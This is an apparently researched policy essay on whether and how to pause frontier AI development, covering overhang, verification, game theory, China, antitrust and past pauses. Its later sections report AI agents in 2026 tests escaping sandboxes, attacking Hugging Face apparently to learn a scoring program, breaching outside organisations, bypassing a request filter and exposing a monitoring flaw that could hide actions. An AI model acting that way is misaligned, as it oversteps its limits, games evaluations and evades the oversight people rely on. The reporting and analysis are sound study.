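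The evidence is mixed on how much limiting compute slows algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps on compute, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used for frontier models in 2025 might slow it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute. In its main scenario, compute grows more slowly, and AI that can complete a month-long software task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The scenario concerns companies that spend less than the past trend would imply, not a ban, and assumes that AI does not begin to speed up its own research dramatically. The two results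 are compatible if researchers can find new ideas with little compute but need large experiments to learn which ones work at scale. In that case, a pause would end with many untested ideas and fewer proven ones.

Limits on chip production and algorithmic research, such as those in the MIRI draft, would directly weaken the first premise. A training ceiling alone does less, but it prevents some of the build-up of unused advances because developers can use a better algorithm in a permitted run as soon as they find it. Under a complete halt, they would have to wait until the halt ended.

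The second premise doesn't hold if the limits are relaxed gradually, as with Finke's stepwise increases and Plan A's shared capability cap. Gan describes a single developer whose compute quadruples during a one-year pause. Afterward, it can advance at its original pace with one eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for customers and safety research. But somebody has to keep enforcing the limits after the pause. If the agreement collapses because a major country withdraws, the others may drop their limits within days, and the overhang would then arrive all at once.

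History provides weak evidence against the third premise. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a five-year ban that governments then lift completely, and reports no comparable jump in other technologies. Participants in the forum discussion of the same name found two partial exceptions, in land speed records and in the US navy between the world wars. The evidence is weak because probably few of those technologies had inputs that improved as fast as AI chips do, or helped to design their own successors.

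The fourth premise sounds obvious, since a faster jump leaves less time to study each model. Gan's example shows that it depends on where the danger comes from. Some of the danger comes from having a risky model in use, and it grows with every month that people use it. The rest comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties. If that second danger depends only on how far capability advances, moving fast doesn't increase it, and it shortens the time spent with each dangerous model. Gan adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. With a one-year pause at the start and safety research that achieves nothing, the change is

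0.028 (added while waiting) − 0.201 (saved by moving faster afterwards) = −0.173

and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that early models are fairly safe and that most of the danger comes near the end. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk, because people would spend the year with a more dangerous model. So would a pause under the opposite assumption, if the danger of each advance rose steeply enough with its speed. Nobody has measured which assumption is right.

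In the same example, useful safety research matters much more than the overhang. The chance of catastrophe falls to 15 per cent if a one-year pause comes at the start, the research compute moves to safety, and development then resumes at its original pace. It is 20 per cent if a similar pause starts six weeks later and developers then rush ahead with their usual share of compute. The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to relax limits slowly and restrain the growth of compute, but a weak reason to reject a pause unless one also expects safety research to achieve little.

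### If safety research stalls

Suppose a five-year pause is nearly over and safety researchers have made almost no progress. Under Finke's recommendation, the parties would have to agree on a two-year extension to keep the pause in place. A government that expected to win a race could refuse, and training would resume with the danger unchanged.

Governments can promise that a pause will end by a certain date or that models will reach a certain level of safety, but they can promise both only if they know how productive safety research will be at worst. In Gan's baseline, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8 per cent of the danger from all later models, and the most capable model needs to be about 57 times safer than it would be without any research. Reaching that level takes at least 17 months, even with all compute devoted to safety. Gan allows 30 months in total, with 18 months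 of development and a year's delay. If research is half as productive, the minimum rises to 34 months, which exceeds that limit.

Plan A gives priority to safety. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. The parties then face the rising cost of monitoring that Gan describes. A compromise would renew the ceiling automatically for short terms, such as a year, unless the parties agreed to raise it. A country that wanted to resume would then have to withdraw openly and give notice, instead of refusing to sign an extension. Some governments would be less willing to join without a fixed end date.

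The parties should also ask why research has stalled. Critics of pauses argue that researchers learn mostly by testing ideas on new models, so the pause itself could be the cause. If the experts agreed that it was, the parties could permit a few larger training runs for safety research under guard, as the MIRI draft's exceptions would allow, without raising the general ceiling.

### If the experts split evenly

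If a council of ten experts votes five to five on whether to resume development, the result depends on the rule the parties wrote years earlier. The tie keeps the pause in place if the council has to approve relaxing the pause, but ends it if the council has to approve extending it.

A council can tie on whether to resume even when its members' average estimate of the risk is far from the agreed threshold. Suppose that the parties have agreed to resume if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent, and that five members put it at 1 per cent and the other five at 19 per cent. The vote would tie, but the average is 10 per cent, so a council that used the average would continue the pause. However, a member who wanted to prolong the pause could raise the average by reporting 90 per cent. Staying paused also has drawbacks, and Finke suggests that a council could compare the likelihood of catastrophe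 over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement.

Before the vote, the parties could ask the members what evidence would change their minds. If the two sides disagreed about how a slightly more capable model would behave, the parties could triple the ceiling for one closely guarded training run and test the resulting model. This would be safer than lifting the limits but not fully reversible, because even if inspectors ordered the developer to delete the model, the developer would still know how to make it, and someone might already have stolen a copy.

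A split between countries would be harder to resolve. If the American members all voted to resume and the Chinese members all voted against, each government would suspect that the other's experts were following instructions, and more tests might not persuade either. Finke proposes surveying American and Chinese experts now about which risks matter and which methods look most promising. Such a survey would probably find no clear majority, but it would give the parties a record of what the experts thought before their governments had a stake in the answer.

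## Whether rivals would keep the agreement

A government that doubts its rivals' experts will also doubt that its rivals have stopped training. Whether it keeps to a pause itself depends on what it could gain by cheating and how likely its rivals are to notice and respond.

### Two models of the race

Game theorists would describe the race between developers with one of two simple models. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other does. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for one developer.

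| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| The developer races while its rival pauses | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| The developer pauses while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the numbers in the middle column, a developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 1 by racing and 0 by pausing if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. In the right-hand column, a developer that expects its rival to pause should pause too, because it gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above two thirds. An inspector who raised each side's confidence from 50 to 70 per cent could therefore make this pause hold without penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence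 in the rival does not help, so the parties need some way to penalise cheating.

Axios described the American companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to race even if the others pause. In an assurance game, each prefers to pause if the others do. The two models differ only in how much a developer values winning the race, which depends on how dangerous it thinks winning would be. A developer that thinks the winner will probably lose control of its own AI has little reason to want to win. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as a player in an assurance game would. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which fits the prisoner's dilemma better.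 If one side would pause with the other but the other would race regardless, both will race, because the side that would like to pause knows that the other won't.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can do better, because each can punish the other later for cheating. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies which all trusted the same risk assessments could slow down in small steps and watch whether the others followed, though any one of them could restart the race. If one betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma above ends cooperation for good, a cheater gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Cheating then brings no net gain on average if there is at least an even chance of another round each time. This reasoning fails for a country that expects one burst of secret progress to give it a permanent advantage, because it doesn't expect later rounds to matter.

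### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that a party gains G if it cheats undetected, and suffers a penalty L if the others catch it in time to deny it the gain. If q is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

(1 − q) × G − q × L

compared with keeping the agreement. This falls below zero once q exceeds

G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20 per cent, so inspectors could miss most violations and a rival would still expect to lose by cheating.

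The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If more capable AI raised the gain from 10 to 160, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. With the gain still at 10, a cheater who saw only an even chance of the others imposing the penalty would count L as 20, and the threshold would be 33 per cent. That doubt is reasonable, because punishment often hurts the punisher too. A country that responds by resuming its own training brings back the danger it wanted to avoid. If the cheater keeps its gain even when caught, the threshold becomes G/L, so no amount of inspection is enough to deter cheating when the gain is larger than the penalty.

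Slow violations are easier to deter than quick ones. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of noticing a secret project each month, they have a 46 per cent chance of noticing it within a year. Over the 5.7 months that Gan's follower would need to catch up after a two-year pause, the chance is only about 25 per cent, a little above the threshold in the first example.

### What inspectors can check

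| What to check | How | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Sales records, registration and physical counts | Chips that owners failed to declare |
| Data centres | Power supply, satellite images and visits | What the chips are computing, and small sites |
| Use of compute | Job records, embedded auditors and monitoring of networks | Mislabelled work, and tampering by a government |
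| Algorithmic research | Publications, interviews and whistleblowers | Ideas, and experiments that need few chips |

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires a large grid connection. The sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft lets owners keep unregistered need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Inspectors can therefore be much more confident of detecting large training runs than small ones.

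A visit to a data centre can't establish whether its chips are training models or serving customers, because companies can use the same machines for both. Establishing this requires records and people who can check them. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. The AI Futures Project thinks that such auditors, with the government enforcing the rules, should be enough inside the United States, and that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Software could also help. In one method, a protected part of a computer's hardware signs a statement of which program it ran. In another, called a zero-knowledge proof, a company proves a claim about a computation without revealing its data. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would find it hard to defeat these methods without physically tampering with their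 own machines.

A government might well tamper with them, or interfere with equipment before it reaches the data centre. The group therefore thinks an international agreement would need stronger hardware checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between machines and modifications that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Engineers still have to develop these checks, and if governments agreed to a pause before they were ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. It is much easier to check that a data centre is switched off than to check what a busy one is doing, so today's verification methods suit a crude and expensive halt better than a precise limit. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together.

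Auditors must also be independent of the companies they check. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluator has been lenient with Anthropic, and METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in February. But a Chinese official would have even less reason than an American critic to trust an auditor Anthropic had chosen and paid, so each side would want its own inspectors.

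Research on algorithms is the hardest part to verify, because researchers can first test an idea on a few chips. Embedded auditors would see what a company's staff worked on, but not what former employees did elsewhere. The chance of catching a small group working in secret could easily be below 20 per cent, even if inspectors were very likely to find a large training run. An agreement that depends on stopping algorithmic progress, as the MIRI draft does, is therefore more vulnerable to cheating than one that limits only large training runs.

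### The argument about China

Amodei opposes a pause partly because, he writes in his November essay, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Turned into a full argument against slowing down in the United States, this worry about China has five premises:

1. China would continue if the United States slowed down.
2. It could continue just as fast without new American models to learn from.
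3. The American lead is too short to spend any of it on safety.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of moving fast.
5. No agreement could bring China in.

Amodei does not accept all of them. He favours pacing, which assumes that the United States can safely give up some speed, and he wants to negotiate with China.

There is good evidence that China would continue development, at least at first. The Brussels Times points out that Chinese models are closing the gap and that China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. Chinese models have also gained customers. American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to competing models, has fallen from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. A ceiling imposed now would stop China just as its advantages were starting to have an effect. President Xi did not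 agree to slow AI development when he met Trump in September.

Beijing also rejected Amodei's call outright. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". But according to *The Korea Times*, the essay had also urged the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and the ministry said that all parties should work together on AI. So Beijing rejected a slowdown combined with measures to hold China back. It is much less clear how it would respond to equal limits. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown without a treaty, because it also wants development to go safely, but nothing Beijing has done so far confirms this.

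The second premise is the weakest. Much of China's progress comes from distillation (training a model on the output of a better one) and from algorithms that Americans discovered. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil leading American models. If American companies slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project therefore expects China to need a year to catch up after an American halt, which is longer than the current American lead, which it estimates at about four to eight months.

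Other estimates of the lead are similar. ChinaTalk's was six to seven months, and Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In May Anthropic had argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. Because that longer lead depends on those policies succeeding, six to twelve months is a fairer estimate of what negotiators could count on.

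Whether that is long enough depends on what the United States wants to do with it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and argues that safety laws adding 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training would reduce it only to about 9.8 times. That is a good answer to people who oppose safety testing because of China, but a pause would reduce the advantage far more than testing would. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a race might end with China stealing the winning model soon after an American company built it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might even gain a larger lead where it mattered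 most.

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about which outcome to fear more. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He also thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland expects reducing the risks that far to take much longer than the American lead allows, and thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets Amodei as objecting to an American pause that China does not join. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part. If Amodei thinks it would be, better verification could change his mind about a pause; otherwise, his main disagreement with Lifland is about something other than China.

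Amodei thinks whether China could ever join depends on the agreement. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve AI would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent. The comparison has a weakness. Each superpower could be fairly sure that a few extra missiles would not let the other win a war, but a country that fears losing everything to the first superintelligent system could not be as confident about a rival exceeding the limit.

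The agreement's terms would matter as much as trust. A halt to all training would preserve the United States' lead, and The Brussels Times expects Beijing to see any binding slowdown that way. A shared ceiling on capabilities, like the one in Plan A, would be a better offer to China because both countries would end up at the same level.

### Protection for the companies already ahead

Smaller companies have a similar complaint. A rule that protects the public from AI can also protect the leading developers from competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators voluntarily, then asks governments to require them of everyone else, which Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes as a familiar way of raising rivals' costs. The newspaper borrows the economist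 Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which describes how bootleggers profited from the Sunday alcohol bans that preachers demanded, and argues that Anthropic is playing both parts.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a start-up that makes AI videos, complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but did not discuss controlling the officials who could switch it off.

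David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the most specific accusation. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he said Anthropic's lobbyists wanted federal rules to apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although frontier models now take about 10^27. A start-up that adapted a freely available model above the threshold might then face the same obligations as Anthropic.

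A low threshold can also be justified in good faith. If training efficiency keeps improving at the estimated rates, developers will be able to match today's 10^27 FLOP models with 10^25 FLOP in about two to four years, so a threshold of 10^27 could soon miss dangerous models. Legislators could address much of Sacks's objection by exempting companies that only make small changes to someone else's model or spend little on computing, and by reviewing the threshold every year. Anthropic's response to such amendments would be better evidence of its motives than Amodei's essays are.

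Critics are right that the leading companies could benefit from a slowdown, but that doesn't make the companies' warnings false. Not every kind of slowdown helps the leader. A freeze on training preserves the existing order, whereas a ceiling on capabilities lets weaker companies catch up, and a waiting period most disadvantages the company whose newest model is furthest ahead of its last one. People who worry about both AI and monopoly therefore have reason to prefer ceilings and waiting periods to a freeze.

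### When a pause looks like a cartel

A pause among American companies could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust law that prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn certain agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts ordinarily treat an agreement to limit output as illegal *per se* because it is so likely to harm competition. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

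A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

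Felstead assesses the legal risk of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which varies with its design. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract between the companies is riskiest, because they would be promising one another to cut output. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work. The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, also give a prosecutor proof that the companies agreed to restrain trade.

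Officials have been sceptical about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

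These statements mostly concern talking, but a pause requires companies to agree on what they will build and when. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", which, read literally, wouldn't cover an agreement to stop training either. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction when discussing the best-known precedent, a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. That statement is a useful model for warning a rival about a security flaw, but it doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

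Lawyers have proposed several kinds of legal cover:

- **A business review:** companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge it.
- **New guidance:** the FTC and the Justice Department say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. They have opened a joint inquiry into their guidelines on cooperation between competitors.
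- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act:** this law gives joint research ventures some protection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers the protection only partial for a pacing agreement.
- **Professional ethics:** a body like the American Medical Association forbids its members to build unsafe AI. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* thinks there is a plausible argument for judging such a ban by the rule of reason, but does not claim that it would survive.
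- **A statute:** Congress requires developers to stop at specified thresholds.

A statute would be by far the safest option, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Guidance and business reviews are quicker, but they mainly describe what federal enforcers intend to do, and private plaintiffs and states could still sue. This is a practical reason to prefer Amodei's November proposals for legislation to his September proposal for industry coordination. Felstead considered a statute the least likely solution in the near term.

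### What a promise made alone is worth

A company that pauses alone avoids the antitrust problem because it makes no agreement with anyone, but it can also reverse its decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

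The change follows the logic of the assurance game, in which pausing while a rival races is the worst outcome. Anthropic later wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. But the new condition makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom be met. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, so a competitor could learn little from the policy about whether Anthropic would stop.

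If every developer promised to pause only when it had a significant lead over all the others, at most one company would have to pause at a time, and in a close race none would. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. That position is more useful because several companies can hold it and act on it at once, but each could still wait for another to stop first. A shared starting date and inspector would solve that problem, though they would also turn separate promises into the kind of agreement that a court could examine under the Sherman Act.

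## Pauses that have been tried

Among the best-known pauses in science and arms control, only the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had a start date set in advance and rivals who could watch one another. Biologists began the recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses themselves, and the US government later paused some virus research by withholding funding. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own AI work.

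### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues warned him that the bacterium might escape and infect people, so he postponed the experiment.

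In a July 1974 letter for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other genetic research continued. Nobody inspected laboratories, but few had the necessary skills and most of those relied on public grants, so a scientist who ignored the letter would probably have had trouble publishing the results or getting more money. Berg later said that researchers everywhere had respected the moratorium, though nobody could confirm it.

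The letter asked scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or knew how to contain them, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the seven-month moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. These included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into rules for the research it funded.

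### Bird flu and other viruses, 2012 to 2017

In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Advisers to the US government asked journals to withhold the details. On 20 January 2012, during the dispute that followed, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They continued to study how easily natural strains spread.

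The 60 days were meant for public discussion, but the researchers extended the pause because governments were still deciding which safety rules such work required. In January 2013, after about a year, they declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. They asked scientists with American funding to wait for the US government, which published its rules the next month. The pause had no inspectors either, though the signatories included the leaders of both teams whose work had caused the alarm.

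The next pause followed a series of accidents. In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had contaminated a flu sample with H5N1. On 17 October the government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop too. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a new process for reviewing such research, as it had said in 2014 that it would.

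A funder can easily stop paying for a project, but it must first decide which projects the pause covers. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments on hybrid bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, and its partners in Wuhan. It told the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus, so it relied on them to reveal a problem. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

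### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

By 1958 people in many countries were alarmed about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. The Soviet Union announced in March that it would stop testing, but the United States and Britain continued. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The suspension would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. The United States fitted 37 tests, many of them very small, into the seven weeks before that date. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped as well.

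Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests without visiting, because they release radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. Small underground tests were harder to detect. Experts from both sides agreed in 1958 that a worldwide network of about 180 stations could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, but American scientists then worked out that a large underground cavity could muffle a much bigger explosion. The negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow.

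Weapons designers kept working during the moratorium. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly carried out dozens of experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of explosive. Eisenhower's advisers did not count these as nuclear tests.

Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests before the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, so it had evidently been preparing while the talks continued. The United States resumed testing underground on 15 September. Before the Soviet tests, the three governments had tested almost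 nothing for nearly three years. In 1963 they signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect.

### OpenAI's halts to training

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They apparently did so to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

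On 20 July OpenAI discovered that the agents had also compromised its own research systems. It shut down the service its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The public first learned of this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run was still on hold then, partly because the then-unreleased Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

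OpenAI estimates that the newly required monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

A model escaped again on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in the filter on requests for internet addresses and used it to question an outside chatbot, which was not part of its task. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI had tightened both its monitoring and its procedure for stopping runs that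 summer, but the monitoring worked much better.

OpenAI stopped more this time, pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, that let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it fixed these problems and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

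OpenAI itself decided that its protections were good enough, and it admits that future models may find other gaps. The security company CrowdStrike helped it validate its account of the July incident. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed its internal monitoring earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). None of these reviews checked whether the paused training had stopped. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

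### Anthropic's halt and its delay

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks). The timing suggests that the breaches and the earlier Hugging Face incident prompted these measures. Like OpenAI, Anthropic decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

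On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pre-training of its next model from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which Amodei said was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and wants to replace software from outside suppliers with its own. The Associated Press reports that the delay will continue if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company has not published a test that outsiders could use to judge whether that condition has been met.

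### What the AI pauses left running

Customers would have noticed little. tbreak, a technology site, points out that OpenAI's August announcement concerned training, so its service in the United Arab Emirates kept running. OpenAI also continued smaller training runs and moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. During Anthropic's delay, its staff could still do small-scale internal research and look for better algorithms, which would go into the January run if they passed a safety assessment.

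OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually good evidence of what happens to the chips. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July. Then on 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra further. Over the following week the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss. If a is the share that Astra-class models had before the change, then

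0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

and a is about a quarter. The total therefore fell by only about 0.15 × 0.592 × 0.25, or 2 per cent. OpenAI's researchers had found other uses for the chips.

The new restrictions still served their purpose of keeping a dangerous model in a secure place. They would have done much less to slow AI progress in general, because work on one model can teach researchers how to improve the next. A joint pause would need a rule about how developers may use the freed computing power, like the one Larsen and Dean propose. Anthropic's delay has the same limitation, which is why Lifland expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

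### Why a company's own pause says little about its rivals

After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI had reasons to pause that its competitors didn't share. It needed to find out what had happened and fix the weaknesses that allowed it, and it would have faced more blame for a second attack. Similarly, when a hospital closes an operating theatre after an infection, people don't expect other hospitals to close theirs.

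OpenAI and Anthropic also paused without having to trust anyone. In a coordinated pause, a developer with secure systems may have to stop because a competitor's model failed a test, and stay stopped for as long as the others do. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose a pause they could bear, and each could end it if a rival pulled ahead. Their summer halts may have overlapped, but each company stopped to deal with its own incidents rather than under an agreement.

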